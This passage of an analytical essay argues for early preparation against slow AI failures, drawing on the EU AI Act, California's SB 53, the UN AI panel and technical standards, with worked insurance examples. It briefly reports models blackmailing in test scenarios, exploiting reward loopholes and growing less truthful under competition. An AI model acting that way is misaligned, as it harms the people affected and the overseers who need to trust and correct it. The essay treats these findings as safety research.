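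So developers can fix a known failure, and sometimes the fix extends to situations they did not train for, but they are much worse at knowing whether it has. An insurer in late 2026 could probably train a claims system that behaved well in every test the insurer could think of, but nobody could strongly guarantee how the system would behave in its fifth year.

### Solving first and adopting later

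The simplest advice for avoiding a slow failure would be to solve alignment before adopting AI. Some failures can indeed be found in the laboratory. Anthropic tested Claude in invented scenarios, with no real victims, and discovered that it was willing to blackmail. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* built four environments with deliberate loopholes and found that models often learned to exploit them. Developers can search for such loopholes before release, and it would be reckless not to.

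But Claude 4's failure also shows why the order can't be strict. Nearly all of the harmlessness training for those models consisted of conversations, which Kutasov and colleagues say had been enough while people mainly used AI for chat. It stopped being enough when models began to use tools and act on their own. An insurer that perfected its claims system in year one would have the same problem if hospitals connected their own AI systems to it in year three.

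Other failures cannot be traced to any one system. Colleges closed their adjuster courses because they expected automation, and no test of the claims software could have revealed those closures.

There is also a more technical reason to combine learning with use. Gao and colleagues worked out what should happen if developers collect new feedback at intervals and retrain the proxy each time. Dividing the same total distance d into k rounds should add

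b × d × log k

to the true reward under reinforcement learning. With a at 1, b at 0.1 and d at 10, five rounds would raise it from about 7.7 to 9.3. They derived this from their formula and did not test it, and it assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round. The reasoning behind it is plausible, though. New feedback covers the answers that the system has actually started to give, which people could not have judged in advance because nobody had seen them.

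Solving first therefore has to mean solving only part of the problem before release. Developers can do the work that needs no users, release the system to a few, watch what goes wrong, and correct it while going back is still easy. Whether this is safe depends on how quickly the industry adopts the system. Suppose a fault in the claims system takes two years to show up and one more to fix. Suppose also that 5 percent of the industry uses the system after one year, and that the industry can't go back once that share passes 60 percent. If the share doubles every year, it passes 60 percent after about four and a half years, and the fix arrives in time. If competition makes the share quadruple every year, it passes 60 percent a couple of months before the fix is ready.

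The two cases have the same fault, warning and fix, and differ only in how fast use spreads. "Before competition spreads them" is therefore a better deadline for aligning proxy objectives than "before anyone uses them". Better alignment methods and slower adoption can also partly substitute for each other. For example, a test that revealed the fault in one year instead of two would save even the industry in which use quadruples.

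Christiano hopes that AI systems will help with alignment work during the transition. This depends on the early systems being honest enough to help, and the results on reward-seeking give some reason to doubt that developers could tell whether they are.

### Whether aligned systems would be enough

Critch, like Kulveit and colleagues, thinks that AI systems could together produce a terrible outcome even if every one of them tries to do what its operator wants. Christiano replies that every machine in his 2021 story is misaligned, so the story is no evidence that aligned machines would cause the same outcome. He also thinks that firms run by aligned systems would serve their owners.

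His reply is strongest against the ending of Critch's Production Web, in which companies use up the world's oxygen. No shareholder wants that. If a company's managing system were trying to do what its shareholders wanted, it would at least warn them, and they could tell it to stop. So the story requires either that the systems ignore what shareholders want, which is a failure of intent alignment, or that the shareholders have some reason to carry on.

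Competition can cause harm even when every AI system is aligned with its owner. Suppose there are 100 companies with one owner each. An owner whose company keeps expanding gains 1, but the damage makes every owner, including her, lose 0.05. Each owner is therefore 0.95 better off if her company expands, whatever the others do. If they all expand, each gains 1 and loses 5, leaving everyone 4 worse off than if they had all stopped. A perfectly aligned system would explain this to its owner, but she might still tell it to expand.

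Someone on Christiano's side can answer that the same systems could help the owners negotiate a joint halt and check that everyone kept to it. People have strong reasons to reach an agreement when the alternative is suffocation. In that case, alignment would make coordination easier but not replace it. The two sides probably disagree mainly about how much easier it would be, and no experiment has tested this on anything like the same scale.

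Kulveit and colleagues could raise a different objection, because they are also concerned about people who don't own much. A firm that serves its owners has no need to serve anyone else. The protection Christiano describes is roughly proportional to what people own, so it is weak for someone who lives on wages once AI does the work. One could accept everything he says about firms and still expect most people to lose their influence, though this would be a less complete catastrophe than the one in Critch's story.

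*Moloch's Bargain* is consistent with both sides' accounts. Its models became less truthful despite instructions to be truthful, which looks like a failure of intent alignment that better training could correct. But those instructions came from researchers who had nothing to sell. A company that was losing customers because its system was honest might drop the instruction, and its next system could then be deceptive while perfectly aligned with the company. El and Zou did not measure how many sales a company would lose by insisting on honesty. If the loss is very small, Christiano's optimism about aligned firms looks reasonable, but if it is large, the firms' owners will be under pressure to want deceptive systems.

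The dispute affects how to divide early effort more than whether to make it. Critch also considers alignment necessary, so work on better objectives is worth doing on either view. But if he is right that alignment is not enough, a society that devoted all its preparation to it could reach the crisis with systems that obey their owners but no way for those owners to agree on what the systems should do.

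## Building institutions and regulation early

Owners who want a joint halt need an institution that can draft the terms, check compliance and penalise violators. According to Premise 3, remedies like this take years to build. Recent AI laws provide a rough test of this, because official records show when work on each law began and when companies had to start obeying it.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act was the first comprehensive AI law. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law bans some uses of AI and places strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as credit scoring, sorting job applications and scoring exams.

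The Council of the EU's *Timeline* begins in October 2020, when EU leaders asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The member governments agreed their position in December 2022, reached a deal with the European Parliament in December 2023 and gave final approval in May 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a little over 39 months after the proposal.

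Companies did not have to obey most of the EU AI Act on that day, because its rules apply in stages, and the EU has since postponed several of them. The table compares the European Commission's earlier schedule with its current one, the *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
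| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National schemes for testing new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 (2 December 2027 according to the Council of the EU) |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
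| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

As of December 2026, companies have to follow the bans, the rules on general-purpose models and the transparency rules, and authorities can enforce all three. The first high-risk duties will start a year later, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them, and the last will start more than seven years after the proposal.

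Legislators took about eight months to postpone rules that had been more than five years in preparation. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025 in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the June 2026 vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendments were in force by 29 July, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported, four days before the main high-risk duties would have begun.

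The delay happened partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) also mentions difficulty in setting up national authorities. Both problems support premise 3, since the EU had a finished law but lacked much of what it needed to apply it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are more cosmetic than real. If she is right, the EU could reach December 2027 with the same problem.

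The new ban on sexual deepfakes took much less time. Negotiators added it while working on the postponement, and it applies about 13 months after the Commission opened the law to amendment. The harm was easy to see and describe, and the EU could add the ban to a law that already had a list of prohibited practices, penalties and authorities to enforce it.

This matters for the insurance regulator, who gets her warning in year eight and has a deadline of year ten. If she has to start a law from nothing and it takes as long as the high-risk rules, it will apply in the second half of year fourteen. If she can amend an existing law as quickly as the EU added its ban, the amendment will apply early in year nine. But training adjusters takes five years however fast legislators work. These differences fit the weak reading, since a late decision can work if people have already built what it depends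 on.

### How far AI moved in the same years

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the Commission proposed the AI Act and six days before the member governments agreed on their position. Legislators then had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. Chatbots went from a novelty to 700 million or more weekly users, by Bengio and colleagues' count, in about the time the Act took to get from proposal to entry into force.

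Training methods also improved. Even at the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cited, a factor of three each year, a developer in December 2027 would need only about one 1,400th of the computing power that the same ability required in April 2021. (This assumes that the rate holds for the whole period, which it may not.)

A law can remain useful even when AI changes faster than lawmakers can respond. A ban on social scoring, for example, applies however capable the model is. The gap in speed is most worrying for rules that depend on what AI could do when they were drafted, and for harms that grow with the number of users.

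### State and federal law in the United States

California passed a narrower law much faster. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

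A year understates the lead time, though. Wiener had also written a stricter bill, which he introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed, and SB 53 built on the debate over it. Counting from that earlier bill's introduction, the process took almost two years and ended with a weaker law. Legislators saved time partly by asking for less, since publishing a safety plan requires no new inspectors and a company can do it without changing much else.

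SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model at that threshold a year later with a third of the computation, and the new model would fall outside the law. To address this, the law requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, though someone still has to act on the recommendations.

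State laws are also vulnerable to *pre-emption*, in which federal law overrides them. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but it gives companies a reason to wait and see whether the law will survive. Congress could replace the state rules with a national one, but Londono forecast that any strict bill in the incoming Congress would have to get past a veto. The simple sum V + L leaves out the risk that a state's remedy can arrive in time and later be overridden or struck down.

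### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The slow failure stories involve rivalry between countries, which neither California nor the EU can end alone. In September 2024, the UN General Assembly decided to create an international scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set out the details eleven months later. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, and they released a preliminary report on 1 July, 21 months after the original decision.

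The UN set up its AI panel and dialogue fairly quickly for a body with 193 member states, but neither has much power. The panel's yearly report has to be "non-prescriptive", so the panel may assess risks but not tell governments what to do. The dialogue lasts at most two days a year. Both exclude military AI, so they don't address the rivalry that stops countries from shutting down the automated economy in Christiano's 2021 story. The UN has to staff them from its existing resources, supplemented by voluntary contributions.

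The United States voted against the panel's membership and called the two bodies a "significant overreach". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay also opposed. The large majority matters less than it seems to, because many of the leading AI companies are in the United States.

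More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part in the first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found little common ground in their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the statement from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The most consistent theme was universal access to AI, along with the ability to govern it.

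Wider access to AI is a reasonable aim for countries that fear being left out, and it is the point on which governments agree most easily. But in the slow failure stories, wider access speeds up adoption, so it could bring U closer unless countries gain the ability to govern AI at the same time as they gain access to it.

The next dialogue takes place in May 2027. Its chairs have to seek "common understandings" on priorities before a review in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). At that review, governments may also decide whether the panel and dialogue continue. The best likely result three years after the original decision is therefore an agreed list of priorities, with any treaty coming later. The panel's members have warned that governments may get clear evidence only after the chance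 to use it has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### Institutions in which several groups decide together

The UN calls its dialogue multi-stakeholder because companies, researchers and campaigners attend alongside governments. In a full multi-stakeholder institution, these groups also make decisions together. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets rules for certifying timber, works this way. Each member belongs to an environmental, social or economic chamber, and each chamber has a third of the votes regardless of its size.

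Such an institution could help in a slow failure because no single group sees all of it. In the insurance example, the regulator has complaint counts, the hospitals know how many staff could still process claims by hand, the colleges know which courses they are closing, and doctors see patients going without treatment. If they met regularly, they might work out what was happening years before the doctor's report, which would make V earlier.

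They could also make bargains that the regulator has no authority to impose. She probably cannot order a college to train adjusters, even though she may be able to order insurers to hire them. Suppose a college will keep its adjuster course open only if 200 graduates a year can expect jobs. One insurer promising 20 jobs would not save the course, but ten insurers making the same promise together would, which would preserve the option of going back to human adjusters.

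The best-resourced members can capture an institution like this. If it has twelve working groups, the insurers can send a lawyer to each, while a patients' charity may be able to afford to follow only one. An equal vote on the final text does little for the charity if the insurers' lawyers wrote it. The UN resolution offers some protection by requiring candidates for the panel to disclose conflicts of interest, allowing no more than two members to share a nationality or employer, and requiring donors who pay for delegates from poorer countries to do so publicly. These rules make influence visible, but they do not give the weaker members more staff.

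Even the appearance of influence can do damage. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the UN's AI panel because of a Russian nominee's alleged links to a state-owned bank. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that scientific bodies lose authority if they fail to balance independence with political legitimacy.

Consensus is also slow. If ten groups each have a 90 percent chance of accepting a proposal, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten accept it is only 35 percent. If eight votes are enough, the chance rises to 93 percent. But the majority can then outvote the patients and the doctors, who may be the ones who know what is going wrong.

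A body that can't enforce its agreements also depends on its members' goodwill. An insurer can promise 20 jobs in a good year and withdraw the promise in a bad one. Pairing such a body with a regulator therefore makes more sense than using it to replace one. The members could negotiate how many adjusters each keeps, and the regulator could make the result binding on every insurer.

### Four kinds of remedy

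Most of the laws described so far deal with individual AI systems or the companies that make them, but Kulveit and colleagues propose broader remedies.

"Gradual Disempowerment" calls for governments and researchers to measure people's influence over society. In the economy, they could track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. In politics, the complexity of new laws might roughly indicate whether people can still understand them. In culture, researchers could track how much of what people read and watch still comes from human authors.

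A statistics office could start on some of this fairly quickly by adding questions to its business surveys. But these measures are proxies too. If officials count a decision as human whenever a person signs it, insurers can keep the count of human decisions high by employing someone to approve 500 refusals a day. Measurement would help most if nobody gained much from a good score, or if the statisticians occasionally changed the questions.

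Another group of remedies limits the influence of AI directly. Besides mandatory human oversight, Kulveit and colleagues suggest restrictions on AI systems owning assets or trading in markets, higher taxes on income from AI, and social norms against overly autonomous systems. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, partly because companies will try to get around them and countries compete. If cautious countries give up growth to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least influence.

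A stopgap can still be enough. Suppose a rule on human oversight delays the point of no return by five years before companies find ways around it. That is long enough if a lasting remedy needs four more years of work, but if the remedy needs ten, the rule only postpones the failure. Limits are therefore much more valuable when somebody is using the extra time to develop a remedy.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose ways to strengthen human influence: faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, forecasting tools that help people see where things are heading, and requirements that people be able to understand what AI systems produce in areas such as law and science. They warn that more direct control is not always better, since a direct democracy might be more vulnerable if AI had already changed the culture in which citizens form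 their opinions.

The last remedy is system-wide alignment, which means keeping the whole combination of people, institutions and AI systems in line with human interests. For this they have a research question rather than a policy. They say that nobody has a compelling picture of how very capable AI could fit into society while people keep real influence, and that finding one will probably take fundamental research. Nobody can yet describe the remedy, so nobody can estimate L for it. This is a reason to start the research early, but it also shows that premise 4 supports little beyond measurement and temporary limits.

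Existing laws cover only a small part of this list. The AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems are a limit of the second kind, but they do not apply until December 2027. SB 53 requires companies to report incidents, but a slow loss of influence may never produce a reportable incident. Neither law requires anyone to measure how much influence people still have.

### When a remedy moves the problem

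Kulveit and colleagues also warn that fixing one part of society can put more strain on another. Their main example is taxation. If AI does most of the work and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people can still afford food and rent after losing their wages.

Before this change, the government depended on its citizens for revenue, so it had reasons to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to their complaints. Afterwards, citizens depend on the government for income. Where they used to pay 1,000 a month in tax, for example, they might now receive 1,000 a month in benefits. The government used to lose money when they stopped cooperating, but now it can save money by paying them less. People have escaped one danger by relying more on the state, which is also under pressure to replace its officials, police and soldiers with AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare this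 to countries that live on oil revenue and so need their citizens' consent less.

They see the same pattern in culture. A government could protect people from manipulative AI content by regulating what AI systems may publish. But deciding what counts as manipulation also gives the government more power over what citizens know about it.

This does not rule out taxing AI, which they themselves propose, but how governments spend the money matters. They suggest using part of it to subsidise human participation in important sectors. In the insurance example, a levy on automated claims could fund pensions for unemployed adjusters or pay them to keep handling a tenth of all claims. Both would support the adjusters, but only the second preserves a skill that hospitals and the regulator may need. Even so, adjusters who live on a subsidy have less bargaining power than adjusters the insurers need.

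The timing of such a bargain matters too. Voters can demand strong legal guarantees of their income while the state still needs their taxes and labour, but they have less to offer once it no longer does. This is one of the better arguments for acting early on institutions in particular, although a government that doesn't need its citizens might find ways around the guarantees.

### Why preparation gets too little money

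Politicians have weak incentives to pay for any of this. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra analyzed US county-level data on natural disasters, federal spending and presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They found that the president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief after disasters, but they detected no gain from spending on preparedness, such as work to protect buildings from floods.

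Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of future damage. A president who moved a million dollars from relief to preparedness could expect to save the country about 15 million dollars, but would lose whatever votes the relief would have brought. Some of the savings would also come under later presidents, and nobody could identify which houses would otherwise have flooded.

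The estimate does not transfer to AI. Engineers know how to protect a house from a flood, and the US has had enough floods to measure the results, but nobody has seen whether preparing for a slow AI failure works. The ratio could be much higher than 15 to 1 because the possible loss is so large, or close to zero if the money goes to the wrong institutions. The finding about votes probably transfers better, because a reserve of claims adjusters is even less visible than a flood barrier.

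Governments do sometimes prepare early. The EU passed the AI Act without a disaster to prompt it, and California passed SB 53. But the parts that went through easily required little of governments, and the EU postponed some of the parts that needed new standards and working national authorities.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that this kind of neglect gets worse over time. AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make visible crises look more urgent than slow structural problems. Governments move money and experts from prevention to emergencies, and specialists leave because their work keeps being interrupted. With fewer people able to judge long-term questions, officials delegate more of them to AI. Eventually people's values change while the values built into those systems stay fixed, and nobody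 has the expertise to object.

If this is right, L is not constant. A remedy that takes five years to build today might take ten after a decade of crises, because the people who could have built it will have left. That would make the case for starting early stronger than premise 3 claims.

Sahoo's argument is theoretical, however, supported by equations and a computer simulation but no data from real institutions. In the simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. These numbers are not forecasts, since they follow from the model's assumptions and show only what the mechanism could do if it works as described.

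Sahoo's main practical proposal is to give institutions concerned with prevention constitutionally protected budgets, which legislators could change only by a supermajority. This would stop governments from diverting the money to an emergency. In the insurance example, the regulator could keep her adjusters in training through seven quiet years, even if the insurers complained about the cost every year.

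The same protection would keep a mistaken programme running. If the regulator had put the money into auditing complaint counts, a third of the legislature could block moving it to something useful. A budget that guarantees an amount for prevention but lets a simple majority decide how to spend it would avoid much of this problem, although the insurers would then lobby over what counts as prevention.

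## Setting technical standards now

Even a regulator with a secure budget and trained inspectors needs technical standards to inspect against. A technical standard is a published specification that settles details in advance, such as what a system must record, precisely enough that different firms' products work together or that an outsider can check them. If one insurer's system records why it refused a claim and another's records only the refusal, inspectors can't compare the two.

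### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Most standards come from committees of experts, usually paid by their employers, who negotiate until nearly everyone can accept the text. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish international standards, and CEN and CENELEC publish European ones. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes guidance and helps industry agree on its own standards.

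Following a standard is normally voluntary, but the law can make it very attractive. Since 1985, EU product laws have set out only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to *harmonised standards*, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard, reviews the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a company following the standard obeys the corresponding part of the law (a *presumption of conformity*), while a company that doesn't follow it has to prove that it complies.

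Buyers can also make a voluntary certificate effectively mandatory, as when public hospitals deal only with insurers whose claims systems have one. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part in US work on standards for AI agents before those standards influenced procurement and supervision. Insurance could add to the pressure, for example if the companies that insure the insurers charged more to cover an uncertified system.

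A standard can also become binding through use alone. Once most drivers on an island keep to the left, the next driver will do the same even without a law.

### How a few early users can decide the outcome

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled what happens when a technology improves as more people adopt it. Users arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses permanently between two technologies. Half of them naturally prefer the first and half the second, but each technology is more valuable the more people have already chosen it. Arthur had set out the mathematics in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

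Suppose insurers are choosing how their claims systems will keep records. A brief format stores only the outcome of each claim, while a full format also stores the evidence and reasons behind it. Small insurers prefer the brief format because it is cheap, and large ones prefer the full format because it helps them find mistakes.

| | Value of the brief format | Value of the full format |
|---|---|---|
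| Small insurer | 10 + number already using it | 8 + number already using it |
| Large insurer | 5 + number already using it | 9 + number already using it |

If everyone ended up with the same format, the bonus from other users would be the same for either one. The basic value would average 7.5 with the brief format and 8.5 with the full one, so the full format would serve the industry better.

The full format may still lose. If the first five insurers are all small, the brief format leads by five. The next large insurer then gets 5 + 5 = 10 from the brief format and 9 from the full one, so it chooses the brief one, and so does every insurer after it. Similarly, small insurers stop choosing the brief format once the full one leads by three. (I assume an insurer keeps its natural preference when the values are equal.) The lead moves up or down by one at random until it reaches one of these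 limits. The brief format wins three times in eight, and on average the contest is decided after 15 insurers have chosen, even if thousands more follow.

The regulator could settle the choice of format cheaply at the start. Even if the first three insurers were all small, subsidies totalling slightly more than 3 would persuade them to adopt the full format, and the rest would then adopt it without a subsidy. If she waited until the brief format led by 500, she would have to pay each large insurer more than 496 to choose the full format.

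That second figure is exaggerated, because the benefit of extra users usually levels off. Arthur noted that both technologies can survive when it does. His model also leaves out firms that promote their own technology and software that translates between formats. AI systems that write software could make translation much easier, but translation software can't recover reasons that the brief format didn't store.

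The patients don't appear in the table. They would gain most from the full format, because it would help them challenge a refusal, but they don't choose the format.

### The keyboard dispute

Arthur's most famous example was the QWERTY keyboard, which he called "manifestly inefficient" for modern touch-typing. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 to stop his machine from jamming. Remington then produced about 1,000 of these typewriters, employers bought them, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it. The Dvorak layout of 1932 was supposedly much faster, but it never caught on.

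*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. A 1944 US Navy test had found improvements of up to 75 percent among typists retrained on Dvorak, but according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, a 1956 government test failed to confirm this, and later research found little or no advantage. Three ergonomic studies cited in *The Fable of the Keys* put Dvorak about 2 to 6 percent ahead.

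Whether switching from QWERTY to Dvorak makes sense depends heavily on how much faster Dvorak is. Suppose a typist needs 100 hours to learn Dvorak and types for 500 hours a year. If Dvorak were 75 percent faster, the typist would recover those 100 hours in less than six months, so it would be very strange for every employer to ignore it. If it were only 5 percent faster, recovering them would take about four years, and staying with QWERTY would be sensible.

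Arthur's model shows that a worse technology can win under certain assumptions. Liebowitz and Margolis discredited the model's best-known example without refuting the model, so anyone who claims that worse technologies often win needs other evidence. A widely used standard is still hard to replace, whether it is good or bad.

A slow keyboard harms typists and their employers, so they have a reason to switch if the harm is large. Insurers lose little from a claims record that patients can't use, and may even save money because of it. The keyboard dispute therefore offers little reassurance about standards that mainly harm people who don't choose them.

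### AI standards in December 2026

The most useful standards for a slow failure would let a person understand, contest and reverse an AI system's decision. The main standards so far address these needs only partly.

| Standard | What it fixes | How hard it would be to change |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act | How a provider of high-risk AI organises and documents its work | Hard, since a replacement needs a new round of negotiation and EU review |
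| Draft EU standards on logging, transparency and human oversight | What a system records, what people can see and how they supervise it | Easy while they are drafts, then as hard as EN 18286 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How any organisation manages its use or development of AI | Fairly hard, because companies build procedures and certificates around it |
| NIST's work on AI agents | Guidance on agents' security, identity and permissions | Easy while it is voluntary and few buyers require it |
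| Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent | The messages by which agents use tools and pass tasks to one another | Easy to extend, hard to alter at the core |

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended deadline in August 2025, according to the European Parliament. Digital Policy Alert's timeline shows that EN 18286, one of those standards, gained legal effect only on 14 October 2026, 41 months after the request.

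CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle among the subjects it covers. These could help an inspector find out who approved the claims system and how they tested it. But an insurer could have excellent documents and still refuse to pay for treatment that people need.

The drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight come much closer to what a patient or doctor would need. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists all three as still under development. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the others take as long, committees will have to adopt them by the end of August 2027 for them to be in effect when the first high-risk duties begin that December. Companies would then have no time to apply them before the duties begin.

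The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models, though an insurer might well build its claims system on one. It refers the makers of these models to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks through which an organisation controls its AI. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. The standard helps a regulator know whom to question, but it doesn't give a patient any particular way to reverse a decision.

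Europe has kept some of its standards work separate from international efforts. The trade union confederation ETUC (2024) reported that the European committee had declined to develop two key standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and IEC because of the specific European context. Separate standards cost companies more, but they leave a second design in use if one turns out badly.

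NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) includes voluntary guidelines to support industry's standards, help for open protocols, and research on security and agents' identities. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on how to identify agents and control what they may do. If a hospital's agent submits a claim and an insurer's agent refuses it, reliable identities would at least show whom each agent acted for, which the patient must know to contest the refusal.

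The initiative's stated aims also include wide adoption of agents and American dominance in the technology. More secure agents are better, but they will probably also spread faster, which could bring U closer.

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that break an operator's controls. Like SB 53's reporting rule, these practices could miss a slow failure entirely.

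Companies created the agent protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, released in November 2024, gives AI models a common way to find and use outside tools. Google's Agent2Agent, announced in April 2025, lets agents describe their abilities and hand tasks to one another. The 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol recommended, but did not require, that a person be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool. Agent2Agent lets one agent cancel a task another is still doing. Undoing a task is harder than cancelling it, and a common cancel command doesn't help a patient whose insurer has already refused treatment.

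### Too late or too early

NIST launched its initiative 15 months after Anthropic released its protocol. By then, developers had already built tools around the companies' designs, so a standards body that wanted something very different would have had to persuade them to rebuild. The risk of waiting is that companies choose a design that solves their immediate problem, usually getting systems to work together, and leave out features that mainly benefit outsiders or make them optional.

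The opposite mistake is to standardise a poor measure. Suppose slow replies are the main complaint about insurers in year one, so a committee requires them to answer 95 percent of appeals within ten days. A claims system that learns to meet this target may learn to refuse appeals because a refusal is the quickest answer. The insurers pass their audits, and the regulator reports that appeals are working well. The standard has become a proxy objective, and pressure to meet it can cause the same damage as pressure to lower the complaint count.

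A bad standard can be worse than one company's bad target because it puts the same fault in every company. If ten insurers used ten different measures, an insurer with healthier patients might show that something was wrong with the others. When they all use one measure, that comparison isn't possible and the warning comes later. With a harmonised standard, the insurers would also have a presumption of conformity while they refused the appeals.

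This is more likely if the companies under inspection have most of the influence over the text. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting in Europe. It had asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts involved, but the Commission said it held no documents showing them. The Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials observe the committee's work and that it reviews the finished standards, but has no power to interfere in their technical content. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman asked for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

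Committees can reduce both risks by deciding separately when to set each kind of standard. Record-keeping standards do the most good when set early. People can ignore a field in a claims record that turns out to be useless, but nobody can reliably add the missing reasons for a decision eight years later. Full records do have drawbacks, particularly for privacy, because they contain more medical information that someone could steal. A score for how well a system treats patients is riskier to set early, because insurers will start to optimise for it as soon as a certificate depends on it.

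### Making standards easier to correct

Standards bodies, like legislatures passing early laws, can act on weaker evidence if they can correct their mistakes easily. They have several ways to keep an early mistake from becoming permanent.

A *review date* requires a committee to decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw a standard. ISO normally reviews its standards at least every five years, an interval better suited to slower-changing technologies than to AI. Even at the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cited, a limit based on computing power would be off by a factor of 243 after five years. Shorter intervals help only if experts have time to do the reviews, and Europe's experts are still struggling to finish the first versions of their AI standards.

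EU law also lets the European Parliament or a member state object to a harmonised standard between reviews, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's legal effect. That could fairly quickly stop a bad standard from protecting insurers, but the committee would still have to write a better one.

A *performance requirement* specifies a result and leaves the method open. A fixed design might require a person to approve every refusal, but an insurer could comply by having someone approve refusals without reading them. A performance requirement might instead require reviewers to catch at least 90 of every 100 wrong refusals that the regulator secretly adds to their caseload. This makes unread approvals much harder to get away with and allows for better methods later. The catch rate is still a proxy, though, and an insurer could try to work out which cases are tests, so the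 regulator would have to keep changing them.

*Versioning* means publishing numbered editions and planning for the next one from the start. CEN and CENELEC relied more on versioning when they tried to speed up their AI standards. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result in its public enquiry can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next edition. They described the measure as exceptional and temporary. It is a reasonable way to save time if the next edition arrives promptly, but until then companies may be following a text with known faults.

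Adam Leon Smith, chair of the AIQI Consortium, described a conflict between meeting the AI Act's deadline and producing technically sound standards with broad agreement. He mentioned heated disputes among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods and participation. The losing side can try again when the standards are revised for a second edition.

Versioning also works less well when many systems depend on one another. Suppose the first edition of an agent protocol has no command for reversing a completed decision, and the second adds an optional one. After some years, 90 percent of systems support it. If a claim passes through five systems, and support in each is independent of the others, the chance that all five can reverse their part is 59 percent. The committee could require the command in the third edition, but that would cut off every hospital and insurer still using older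 software. If the first edition had required the command, when few systems used the protocol, almost nobody would have had to rebuild anything.

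## Decisions made during a crisis

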